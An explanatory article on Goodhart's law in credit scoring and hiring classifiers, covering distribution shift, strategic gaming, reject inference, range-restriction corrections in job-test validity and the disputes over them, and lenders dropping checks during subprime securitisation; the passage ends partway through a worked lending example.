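# Goodhart's law in credit and hiring classifiers

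## What a screening score predicts, and how the prediction can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975 about the money supply, and others have since applied it to exams, hospitals and the scores that lenders and employers use to sort applicants. Lenders can't see in advance who will repay, and employers can't see who will do the job well, so they use proxies, which are measured quantities that stand in for unmeasured ones. Past late payments and degrees are proxies that were correlated with repayment or job performance in earlier cases. A proxy can work for years and then stop working, sometimes because people have begun to use it and sometimes for unrelated reasons.

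### How lenders and employers build a score

The usual tool is a classifier, a procedure that sorts cases into groups, here "accept" and "reject". To build one, a lender starts with the records of past borrowers, who are called the training population. Each record contains features, which are facts about the person that the model can use as input (income, debts, missed payments), and a label, which is an outcome recorded later. A statistical program searches for the combination of features that best predicts the label in those records. The lender uses that combination to score each new applicant, then picks a cutoff, accepts the people above it and rejects the rest.

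The score estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome Y (the label) among people with features X. Lenders usually convert this probability to a scale on which a higher number means a lower risk.

The target is what the lender wants to know, and the label is a proxy for it. In lending, the target is an applicant's willingness and ability to repay, which no file records. A typical label is whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. This label can be wrong in either direction. Someone who stops paying in month 30 counts as a good borrower, while someone who falls that far behind during a hospital stay and then repays in full counts as a bad one. Lenders also face the problem of selective labels, because they see repayment only for the applicants they accepted.

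The gap can be much wider in hiring. The target is job performance, but performance ratings are patchy and exist only for people who were hired. Every old application records whether the applicant was hired, so a developer may use that as the label instead. The resulting model predicts what past recruiters would have decided. If those recruiters favoured one university for no good reason, the model will favour it too, and it will still do well in testing, because the test compares its predictions with the same recruiters' decisions.

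### Accuracy and shift

A score can be accurate in two senses. Rank-ordering is how well it places better risks above worse ones, whatever the level of the predictions. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match actual ones, so that about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% default. Suppose a lender predicts default rates of 5% in one group and 10% in another, and the actual rates are 10% and 20%. The order is right, but each prediction is half the actual rate. The error won't change whom the lender chooses if it only wants the safest thousand applicants, but the lender will lose money if it sets interest rates by predicted risk. A model that predicts the overall average for everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the lender choose between applicants.

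Once a score is in use, the applicants may stop resembling the training population. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of change, based on the identity P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), where X is an applicant's features and Y is the outcome. In covariate shift, the mix of features among applicants, P(X), changes, while the outcome rate among people with the same features, P(Y | X), stays the same. In conditional shift, P(Y | X) changes.

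In a hypothetical pool of loan applicants, 20% have a late payment on file and default at a rate of 20%, while the other 80% have clean files and default at a rate of 5%. The overall default rate is 8%. If the lender advertises in a new city and half its applicants now have a late payment on file, the overall rate rises to 12.5%, but the score is still right about each group. This change in the mix of applicants is called covariate shift. Conditional shift occurs if, for example, a large local employer closes and people with clean files start to default at a rate of 10%. The score is then wrong about them, and reweighting the two groups won't fix it.

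Much of the statistical work on shifting data assumes the milder kind of shift. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that studies of covariate shift commonly hold P(Y | X) fixed and let P(X) change for outside reasons. When people alter their features to get a better decision, neither assumption holds, because the features change in response to the rule and P(Y | X) changes with them.

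### Goodhart, Lucas and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a joke about the money supply. Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and worked on a question that divided economists at the time, whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people would want to hold. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) recounts that the Bank's 1970 study found quite stable relationships for both M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting the direct limits on lending by the main British banks, which had been in place more or less continuously since 1939. If demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could control the growth of money through interest rates alone.

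The new regime, Competition and Credit Control, began in 1971. The 1975 paper that Goodhart reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) calls experience with it "troublesome and at times unhappy". In 1972 and 1973 £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Although the equation for M1 held up, the one for £M3 broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax monetary policy for this, but Goodhart attributes much of it to the change of regime. The freed banks competed for deposits by offering better interest, until some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back in a bank.

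A similar failure abroad prompted Goodhart's law. Equations for the demand for money became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and the equation for the measure that the central bank had adopted almost always failed worst. In a footnote for a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart's later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

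The comparison behind it is still a good one. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of the early 1970s could have upset any monetary equation, so a general breakdown would prove little. The extra breakdown in the chosen measures points to control. But by the same account, each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable record so far. The best record among several is partly due to luck, so the chosen measure will usually look worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to the choice. This may explain part of the extra breakdown.

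In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas supplied the theory that the footnote lacked. The coefficients in an economic forecasting model's equations summarise how households and firms behave. That behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so if the policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and coefficients estimated under the old policy are wrong for judging the new one. Economists had normally treated the coefficients as a constant, θ, but Lucas wrote them as θ(λ), where λ describes the policy.

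One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Assume that sellers produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected, and that they expect the average inflation rate, π. Then

output = usual output + b × (actual inflation − π).

While π is constant, an economist who plots output against inflation will find a dependable slope, b. If a government tries to exploit the slope by raising inflation permanently, π will rise too, the bracket will average zero again, and output will return to its usual level. The slope is real and useful for short-term forecasts, but a government can't use it to raise output permanently.

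*Goodhart's law* presents the law as containing the core of Lucas's critique and going a little further, because it also covers how the authorities themselves may respond to a target. Authorities who set a target have a reason to show that they met it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook other people's manipulation.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities. She was reworking a line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Goodhart credits Strathern with the wording, but papers on machine learning often don't. Björkegren and colleagues, for instance, state the idea in nearly those words and attribute it to Goodhart's 1975 paper. Strathern's version leaves out the words "tend to", which are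 in Goodhart's 1975 sentence, and its "target" is a figure that people are trying to hit, not the target of a prediction. Goodhart's sentence applies to a credit score whenever a decision depends on it, even if the score is nobody's official goal.

Nearly fifty years after Goodhart stated his law, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) applied its original wording to scoring algorithms, including those for consumer credit, in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. In their model, the training data are clean but later applicants manipulate their features, which makes the predictions too favourable by an amount they call Goodhart bias.

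### The tailored letter

For example, an employer might receive 1,000 applications, half from people who would do the job well and half from people who would not. When a letter tailored to the vacancy takes an evening to write, 400 of the strong applicants and 100 of the weak ones send one. When letters become easy to write, 450 strong applicants and 400 weak ones do.

| | Strong | Weak | Share strong |
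|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, when costly | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| No letter, when costly | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Letter, when cheap | 450 | 400 | 53% |
| No letter, when cheap | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Strong applicants used to be four times as likely as weak ones to send a letter (80% against 20%). They are now only slightly more likely to send one (90% against 80%), though nobody's ability has changed. Because the two groups are the same size, the ratio of these rates is also the odds that a given letter comes from a strong applicant, which have fallen from 4:1 to 9:8.

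An employer who interviews 100 letter-writers will meet about 53 strong candidates, compared with 50 if it picked applicants at random. Only a third of applicants without letters are strong, so letters still help rank applicants to some degree. But a model that learned "80% of letter-writers are strong" is no longer calibrated, because its estimate is now 27 points too high. Both kinds of change have occurred: the share of applications with letters has risen from half to 85%, and a letter has become weaker evidence that an applicant is strong.

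A cover letter helped predict who would do the job well because it took an evening to write, and strong applicants were more willing to spend that time. Writing it didn't make anyone better at the job. Björkegren and colleagues find in simulations that people's efforts to raise a score can make it a better predictor, if the people the decision-maker wants find the effort easiest. If only strong applicants had gained an easy way to produce letters, a letter would have become better evidence than before.

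### Four routes to divergence

Divergence occurs when the link between a proxy and its target weakens or breaks after a score goes into use. This can happen in four ways.

Applicants can change their features. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. This is gaming, a change to a feature that gets a better decision without changing the target. If the child reads the books and learns from them, the same purchase is improvement, because the target improves too. The school's records will show the same number of books in both homes. Much of the theory of how applicants respond to a rule depends on the difference between gaming and improvement.

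A score's predictions can fail when the decision-maker changes its own checks. Suppose a lender fits a score to past loans that a loan officer also reviewed, phoning employers and rejecting anyone whose story was inconsistent. The score works well on those loans, so the lender stops the phone calls. The lender had estimated P(Y | X, and the officer was satisfied), but it now treats that estimate as P(Y | X). Defaults rise at every level of the score, even though applicants behave as they did before. This is close to Goodhart's remark about authorities that change their own conduct.

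A score can stop predicting well when conditions or records change. A recession raises defaults among people whose files look the same as last year's. Changes in record-keeping are less obvious and can do as much harm. If credit bureaus stopped recording some type of debt, people who owed only that type would show no debts on file, and the default rate among people with clean files would rise although nobody had become a worse risk.

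Finally, the label may never have matched the target. A model that predicts past recruiters' choices can keep predicting them accurately, while the employer discovers after a year or two that people with high scores are no better at the work. Those choices were only weakly linked to job performance from the start, and the employer came to depend on that link by using the score.

### Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants

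Writers on AI often use another classification, from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). It defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the relationship between a goal and its proxy. Optimization here includes accepting the cases that score above a threshold. The regressional variant can occur with noise alone. Let the proxy be M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Selecting the highest values of M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise are normally distributed and equally variable, applicants who score two points above the average on M will, on average, be only one point above the average on G.

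How badly the prediction fails depends on the score's largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is weak when the noise is normally distributed, so a higher score M is still worth having. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal G, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, and the highest scorers tend to be worse than those just below them. This is a theorem about a simple model, and the errors in a real credit score may or may not have such tails.

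In the extremal variant, selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, each extra year of experience might help up to ten years but make no difference at thirty. In the causal variant, the user of the proxy changes the relationship by intervening. A developer who uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills can change the wind by building them. In the adversarial variant, other people make the proxy fail by pursuing their own goals. The usual example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

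In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, applicants gaming their features is the adversarial variant, and a lender dropping its checks is the causal one. A label that tracks the target only roughly produces the regressional variant, and also the extremal one if the label misleads most at the top of the scale. A recession fits none of the variants, because no one's selection caused it. The other cases fit only loosely, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

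### Goodhart effects and ordinary drift

Strictly speaking, a failure is an instance of Goodhart's law only if the use of the score caused it. The test is whether the link between score and outcome would have weakened over the same period if nobody had acted on the score. Gaming counts, and so does a lender's decision to drop its checks because it trusts the score. Recessions and most changes in record-keeping cause ordinary drift. A mismatched label is a flaw in how the score was built, and under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, only the part of the damage that grows as the employer selects more strictly is a Goodhart effect.

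The tailored letter has mixed causes, as real cases tend to. Technology made such letters easy to write, but 300 more weak applicants would hardly have sent them if no employer had been reading them. This is therefore a Goodhart effect with an outside trigger.

Pure drift can produce exactly the same numbers in the table. In this second case, universities start to require a tailored letter as coursework, and careers offices attach it to every application their students make. Again 450 strong and 400 weak applicants send one, but nobody is responding to anything an employer did. An employer who has only the application files and the later performance reviews cannot distinguish the two cases, because those records contain X and Y but not anyone's reasons.

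The two cases still call for different remedies. Retraining means fitting the model again on data gathered since it went into use. Doing this once fixes the coursework case, because the new model learns that a letter means 53%. In the other case, the employer stops using letters and relies on, say, portfolios, so applicants start working on their portfolios. Björkegren and colleagues note that this back-and-forth is not guaranteed to settle.

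Successfully retraining a classifier doesn't show why its accuracy fell. Lucas noticed the same problem in economic forecasting, where forecasters did well in the short run by repeatedly refitting their equations. He attributed the drift in the coefficients partly to people adapting to new circumstances and partly to other sources, such as technological change, and refitting helped with both.

To separate the effect of using a feature in a score from the effect of a recession, a lender could also track features that it records but leaves out of the score, and see whether the scored features decay faster through the same recession. Goodhart made a similar comparison between the monetary measures that central banks had adopted and those they had not. However, the scored features were chosen because they fitted past data best, so some of them would have decayed faster anyway.

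## Learning only from accepted applicants, from 1941

Statistical credit scoring began with the files of people who had already received loans. In 1941 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute, published a book on instalment lending by the economist David Durand. *How Risks Can Be Studied* (Durand, 1941) describes how banks and finance companies each sent in a sample of loans that had gone well and a sample that had gone badly. Durand then looked for differences between the two sets of borrowers.

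The label "bad" covered a wide range of loans. Durand had asked the commercial banks for loans that were more than 90 days late, on which a co-signer had paid, or that had ended in legal action or a write-off. In one bank's sample, only 2% of the bad loans were merely late. In another's, 90% were, because the banker had hardly any worse ones to send.

Durand rated each factor with an "efficiency index". At one New England bank, people with under ten years in their occupation had taken out 78% of the bad loans and 54.5% of the good ones. The index for length of occupation was the difference, 23.5. A factor with an index of 100 would let a lender refuse every bad borrower without losing a good one. The highest value in the study was 46, for the size of the down payment on a new car.

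Durand warned that a factor with a low index may still be related to risk, because the lenders had chosen these borrowers carefully. If a lender already screens hard on a factor, the factor will look weak among the people it accepts. A low index means that the lender has little to gain by screening on the factor even harder, but "it does not mean that less emphasis is desirable". Income may be an example. Most of the cash-loan samples showed no relation between income and repayment. Durand (1941) suggests in *Summary of Findings* that this is partly because lenders had already turned away paupers and the unemployed.

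Durand also combined the factors into formulae, forerunners of the credit score, and gave the same warning about them. Lenders had rejected the worst risks before any loan reached the sample, so a formula could reject a few more after the usual selection but could not replace it.

Fair Isaac, the American company behind today's FICO score, began selling scorecards to lenders in the late 1950s. A scorecard awards points for each answer on an application and adds them up. In an early study of a finance company's applications, Myers found that weighting every predictive item equally worked as well as using weights from more sophisticated methods, although one variant did better among the lowest scores. No choice of weights could supply the missing outcomes for rejected applicants.

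### A thousand bankrupts

Suppose 1,000 people with a past bankruptcy apply for a loan. A loan officer interviews them, phones their employers and accepts the 100 who pass. Five of those 100 default. 30% of the other 900 would have defaulted, but nobody finds this out, because they never get a loan.

The lender's file now holds 100 bankrupts and five defaults, with no record of the interviews. A model trained on it predicts a 5% risk for anyone with a past bankruptcy. If the lender then drops the officer and accepts all 1,000, the default rate is

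0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%.

That is 275 defaults, compared with the 50 the model predicted. The lender has made the mistake Durand warned about. It replaced the first selection with a formula meant for culling the applicants who had passed it.

The model can misrank applicants as well as misjudge their level of risk. If applicants with clean files, whom the officer hardly checks, default at a rate of 6%, and accepted applicants with a past bankruptcy default less often, the model will treat a past bankruptcy as a point in an applicant's favour.

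The size of the problem depends on what the officer used to decide. The model goes wrong because of information that affected the decision but was not recorded in the file. If the officer had picked the 100 at random, about 27 or 28 would have defaulted and the model would have been right. It would also have been right if the officer had relied only on features in the model's data, such as income, as long as some people at each income level got a loan.

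A lender that is too optimistic about a group will lose money when borrowers default, and retraining on those defaults will correct its estimate. A lender that is too pessimistic may never discover its error, because it rejects the group and so collects no outcomes from it to retrain on. Accepting a few applicants at random would break this loop, and some hiring algorithms deliberately select unfamiliar kinds of applicant for the same reason.

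### Reject inference

Lenders have mostly tried to fill the gap by estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, using methods known collectively as reject inference.

Reweighting, also called augmentation, adjusts for some kinds of applicant being scarcer among accepted borrowers than among all applicants. The lender calculates the share of each kind it accepted, weights each accepted borrower by one divided by that share, and refits the model. It accepted a tenth of the bankrupt applicants, so each one it accepted counts ten times. Five defaults among 100 borrowers become 50 among 1,000, so the estimated risk is still 5%. Reweighting corrects covariate shift by restoring the right mix of applicants, but it doesn't correct the error here, which is in the default rate among people with the same features.

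Another approach is to assign outcomes to the rejected applicants. The lender fits a model to the accepted borrowers, uses it to predict what the rejected ones would have done, and refits it with those predictions added as labels. The 900 rejected bankrupts get a predicted risk of 5%, or 45 defaults, so the combined rate is again 5%. If the lender instead gives each person the likelier of the two outcomes, all 900 count as good borrowers and the estimate falls to 0.5%, which is less accurate than the estimate from accepted borrowers alone. A lender could also assume that rejected applicants are six times as risky as accepted ones with the same features. That would give the right answer here, but the lender couldn't work out that multiple from its data.

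The most ambitious method comes from the American economist James Heckman, who developed it in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages, which surveys record only for people who have jobs. Applied to loans, it uses two equations:

the officer accepts if a(Z) + u > 0

the borrower repays if b(X) + e > 0

Z and X are recorded features, u is whatever else influenced the officer's decision, and e is whatever else affects repayment. Heckman's model assumes that u and e are jointly normal with correlation ρ, which is positive if the officer's hunches helped predict repayment.

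The lender first fits the acceptance equation to all applicants, since it knows whom it accepted. It can then work out how favourable the officer's hunch about those accepted must have been. When an officer accepts only one bankrupt in ten, the u of those accepted averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so their e averages 1.75 × ρ standard deviations above the mean. In the original version of the method, for outcomes such as wages, the researcher adds this expected u to the second equation as an extra variable. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the lender usually fits both equations together.

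The estimated default rate then depends on ρ. In the example, the lender knows that it accepted 10% of the bankrupts and that 5% of those it accepted defaulted. These records fit equally well with a default rate among all 1,000 of 5% if ρ is 0, about 12% if ρ is 0.25, and about 28% if ρ is 0.5.

To choose between them, the lender needs a variable that affects acceptance but not repayment. Suppose the lender assigns files at random to two officers who judge people in the same way, but one accepts 10% of bankrupts and the other 30%. If ρ is 0, the lenient officer's borrowers will also default at a rate of 5%, and if ρ is 0.5, about 10% of them will default. The lender can then estimate ρ from the difference between the two officers' default rates. Without such a variable, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the normal distribution, which the lender can't check for people it rejected.

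### Hand and Henley's objection

The statisticians Hand and Henley reviewed these methods in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) and argued that they work only with outside information or an assumption that the lender cannot test with its own data.

Two lenders could have identical files, each with 900 rejected bankrupts, even if 5% of those people would have defaulted at one lender and 30% at the other. A method that uses only the files must give both lenders the same estimate, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Without assumptions, the files show only that the default rate among all 1,000 applicants is between 0.5%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and 90.5%, if none would have.

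The argument is sound, but it doesn't mean that every assumption is a bad one. If a computer made the old decisions from recorded features and nobody overrode it, the lender knows that no hunches were involved. A model trained on the accepted borrowers is then right within the range of scores that the lender accepted. Below the old cutoff it has to extrapolate, which is reasonable for scores just under the cutoff and close to guesswork for scores far below it. Even this requires the lender to have kept the old features. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) warns that if the features behind the current score are missing, adding the rejected applicants may not be enough to correct the bias.

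Outside information is usually a credit bureau's record of how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. This is real evidence, but some lenders can't realistically get it, and it also has a selection problem. It covers only people whom another lender accepted, perhaps after its own checks and on different terms, so there is still no repayment record for people whom every lender rejected.

The results in practice are about as poor as Hand and Henley's argument suggests. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* reports that none of the seven reweighting studies it cites found a significant improvement in correcting the bias or predicting default. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) also finds little evidence that reweighting, extrapolation or two-equation models improve scorecards.

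Both papers propose new methods, which is some reason to emphasize the failures of the old ones. Most of the earlier tests also used simple linear models. More basically, a fair test needs repayment records for people the lender would normally reject, and few lenders have any. Testing on accepted borrowers alone can't measure how accurate a method is for everyone else. The same objection applies to self-learning, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* adapts to credit. In self-learning, a model labels the cases it is most confident about, adds them to its training data, and repeats. If its first estimate for bankrupts is 5%, repeating the process only makes it more confident in that estimate.

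*AI-BAAM* (2025) presents a credit score for small Malaysian businesses based on their bank statements, and acknowledges that models trained only on approved applicants suffer from selection bias. Its own model, trained only on approved applicants, rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants high risk, eight medium and none low. The paper concludes that the rejections were based on genuine signs of risk. The result does suggest that the rejected firms' statements resembled those of approved borrowers who did badly. But none of the 264 had a loan to repay, so the test compares the model's ratings with the underwriters' decisions rather than with defaults, and the ratings would be the same whether 20% or 80% of those firms would have defaulted.

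### Job tests and the people who were hired

Employers have the same gap in their records. They can check a job test only against the performance of people they hired, so the test usually looks less useful than it is. In lending, the gap had the opposite effect and made bankrupts look safer than they were.

Psychologists measure a test's validity by the correlation between scores and job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. If an employer hires only people with high scores, the scores of those hired fall in a narrow range, while other influences on performance vary as much as ever. The correlation among those hired is therefore lower than it would be among all applicants, an effect called range restriction.

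The usual correction goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903, and many psychologists know it from Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook on personnel selection. Let r be the correlation among the hired, and let U be the spread (standard deviation) of scores among applicants divided by the spread among the hired. The estimated correlation among all applicants is

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

For example, test scores might have a correlation of 0.20 with performance among the hired and be 1.5 times as spread out among applicants. If scores and performance both have a standard deviation of 1 among the hired, the test accounts for 0.04 of the variance in performance and other factors account for 0.96. Among applicants, the test's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30, or a variance of 0.09, while the variance from other factors is still 0.96. The total variance is 1.05,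 and the correlation is 0.30 / √1.05 = 0.29.

This is extrapolation, as in reject inference. It assumes that performance rises with scores along the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, among people the employer never hired. Psychologists can at least calculate U when they have the rejected applicants' test scores. Often they don't, and the main recent dispute is about what they used instead.

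### The 2022 revision

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that their field had been using too large a U in the formula and had substantially overestimated how well many selection methods work. They included themselves, having used the faulty corrections in their own research and taught them to students.

Their argument depends on how researchers run validity studies. In some studies, an employer tests applicants, uses the scores to hire, and later compares them with performance. In most, researchers give the test to current employees, whom the employer hired on some other basis. Selection narrows the spread of scores far more in the first kind of study. If an employer hires the top half on the test itself, the standard deviation among those hired falls from 1 to 0.60, so U is 1.67. If it instead hires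 the top half on an interview whose results correlate at 0.50 with the test, the variance of test scores falls only to 1 − 0.50² × (1 − 0.60²) = 0.84, which gives a standard deviation of 0.92 and a U of 1.09. Sackett and colleagues could not find correlations much above 0.50 between different kinds of selection method.

Normally, only studies of applicants provide a U. Researchers who pooled many studies had applied the large U from those few to all the rest. In a European review of ability tests, for example, the average correlation was 0.29. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised it to 0.40, and applying a U of 1.61 raised it to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. Other researchers had inferred U from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that the test alone decided who was hired. This can overstate U. A sample of 174 American colleges made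 offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54 for the SAT if they had selected on the SAT alone. The actual average was 1.2.

The most influential estimate in the field was a validity of 0.51 for tests of cognitive ability. It came from John Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service had tried out in hundreds of studies. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised the observed correlation from 0.28 to 0.36, and applying a U of 1.5 raised it to 0.51. But employers in those studies had not used the scores to hire anyone. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a U of only 1.06.

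Sackett and colleagues recalculated the estimates in a well-known 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Where they had no trustworthy figure for how much selection had narrowed the spread of scores, they made no correction for range restriction.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
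| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Life-history questionnaires with data-based scoring | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Range restriction doesn't explain every difference. The new figure for work samples comes from a more recent review. Removing the old correction lowers the figure for cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.36. The further drop to 0.31 comes from adding other data and including all jobs, whereas Hunter's figure covered only jobs of medium complexity. Structured interviews now rank first, but their validity varies a lot from study to study.

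### The replies

The revision challenged a belief that many psychologists regarded as settled, and it drew sharp replies. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and colleagues inferred how much restriction to expect among current employees when they could have measured it. The test battery's manual reports the spread of scores in every sample, and Hunter had used those figures. Scores can be restricted because employers often check a test that they already use for hiring, and dismissals, promotions and good candidates turning down offers can narrow the range further. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, also challenge the case for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected.

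Part of the disagreement is about whether the two kinds of study give similar raw correlations, as they should if both are equally restricted. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite a 1980 review that found 0.23 in studies that tested people before measuring their performance and 0.21 in studies of current employees. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), answer with a 1984 review that, unlike the earlier one, also separated studies by whether the employer had hired on the test. It found 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 when the employer used them. The 1984 review is the better comparison because the dispute is about what happens when a test decides who is hired.

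Hunter's U of 1.5 looks harder to defend after the exchange. Other researchers went back to hundreds of the original technical reports and got about 1.3. Applicants for a particular job also vary about 10% less than the whole workforce, and allowing for this lowers U to about 1.16. Thorndike's formula then raises Hunter's 0.36 to 0.41, well below 0.51 but well above 0.31. The critics favor a higher figure. Ones and Viswesvaran prefer a later method, designed for employers who select on a mix of unrecorded factors, and they cite a reanalysis in which the older formula's estimates were 21% too low in such cases.

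Ones and Viswesvaran also reject the principle behind the revision. Sackett and colleagues had called it prudent to make no correction when U is unknown, since a small underestimate does less harm than a large overestimate. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that a conservative estimate is biased. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to the ranking, which they call "flawed and misleading". If range restriction is worse for some methods than for others, leaving it uncorrected can change the order of the methods.

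This criticism is fair, but the top of the ranking could stay the same even after a substantial correction. Ability tests would need a U of about 1.4 to rise from 0.31 to the 0.42 of structured interviews, assuming no range restriction for the interviews. Hunter's original figure would be enough, but 1.16 would not. Some direct evidence also suggests that current members can stand in for applicants. Fine (2025) compared an assessment's validity among existing and applying consumers at two large financial institutions, with no range restriction among the applicants, and found no significant difference.

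Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, argues from the other side that using corrected validities for selection at all is dubious. That goes too far if an employer wants to know how a test will work on applicants, because the uncorrected figure describes a different group of people. But the correction depends on an accurate U, and U can change.

Newer data suggest that it has. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, pools 153 samples from this century and finds an observed correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and job performance, or 0.22 after corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024) offer an explanation in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*. They compared 649 correlations from four periods and found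 that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education and to employers who use degrees as a proxy for ability. Correcting for range restriction within today's applicant pool makes little difference in about three quarters of cases.

The narrowing now happens before anyone applies. A correlation of 0.16 may describe fairly well what an ability test adds among applicants who all have degrees, but it doesn't show what the test would add if the employer dropped the degree requirement and a wider range of people applied.

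## Subprime mortgages, 1997 to 2007: when lenders stopped checking what the score left out

In the example of the thousand bankrupts, a lender's predictions failed after it dropped its loan officer, even though the same people were applying. Many American mortgage lenders may have done much the same before the 2008 financial crisis. They made subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with recent credit trouble, and increasingly sold those loans instead of keeping them.

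They did this through securitisation. A lender sells its mortgages, a financial firm pools thousands of them, and investors buy bonds funded by the borrowers' payments. In their working paper *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig report that lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. They argue that selling the loans took away the lenders' reason to look closely at borrowers.

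An investor who buys a share in thousands of mortgages can't meet the borrowers, so they have to rely on hard information, meaning facts that a lender can document and pass on. The main facts were the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. The standard FICO score, which is nearly always between 500 and 800, ranks people by their risk of a missed payment or worse in the next two years, using their credit history but not their income or assets. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. People with savings tend to borrow a smaller share, so the ratio is a rough proxy for wealth.

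Soft information is whatever a loan officer learns but can't prove to an investor, such as that the applicant's job may be insecure or that the appraiser may have inflated the value of the house. Soft information matters most when the hard information leaves room for doubt.

### Why a lender that sells its loans stops checking

Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same score and the same loan-to-value ratio. Of these, 800 would default at a rate of 5% and 200 at a rate of 40%, and only an interview can tell them apart. If the lender interviews everyone and turns away the 200, its default rate is 5%. If it lends to all of them, the rate is

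0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

A model fitted while the lender was interviewing borrowers will still predict a 5% default rate after the interviews stop. Someone who monitored only the borrowers' scores would not notice the change, because the scores are the same with or without interviews.

Rajan and colleagues use a small theoretical model to explain why a lender would stop checking. The lender gets hard information for free and can pay for soft information. It doesn't buy soft information when the hard information is clearly good or clearly bad. In the middle range, checking is worth the money, because the lender can reject bad risks and offer the best borrowers a lower rate before they go elsewhere. It then sells a share α of its loans, without choosing which. Investors see the hard information and the interest rate, but not whether the lender checked. Competition forces them to pay exactly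 what they expect a loan to return.

The figures in this example are invented, and all loans carry the same interest rate for simplicity. Each loan is for $100. A borrower either repays $115 or defaults and pays nothing, and a check costs $2. A loan to one of the 800 returns an average of 0.95 × $115 = $109.25, a gain of $9.25. A loan to one of the 200 returns an average of 0.60 × $115 = $69, a loss of $31.

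If the lender keeps all its loans, it checks everyone because that earns more. Checking everyone earns 800 × $9.25 − 1,000 × $2 = $5,400, while lending to everyone unchecked earns 800 × $9.25 − 200 × $31 = $1,200.

Now suppose the lender sells every loan to investors, who trust it to check applicants and pay $109.25 per loan. It can skip the checks, lend to all 1,000 applicants and make $9,250. Even if it checked and found a bad risk, it would lose money by turning the applicant away, because it could still sell that loan for $109.25.

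Investors can work this out too, so they will pay only what an unchecked loan is worth, 0.88 × $115 = $101.20. At that price the lender makes $1,200 without checking. If it checked, it would spend $2,000 and make $1.20 on each of 800 loans, for a net loss of $1,040. So it doesn't check, and no one gets the $4,200 that checking would have added.

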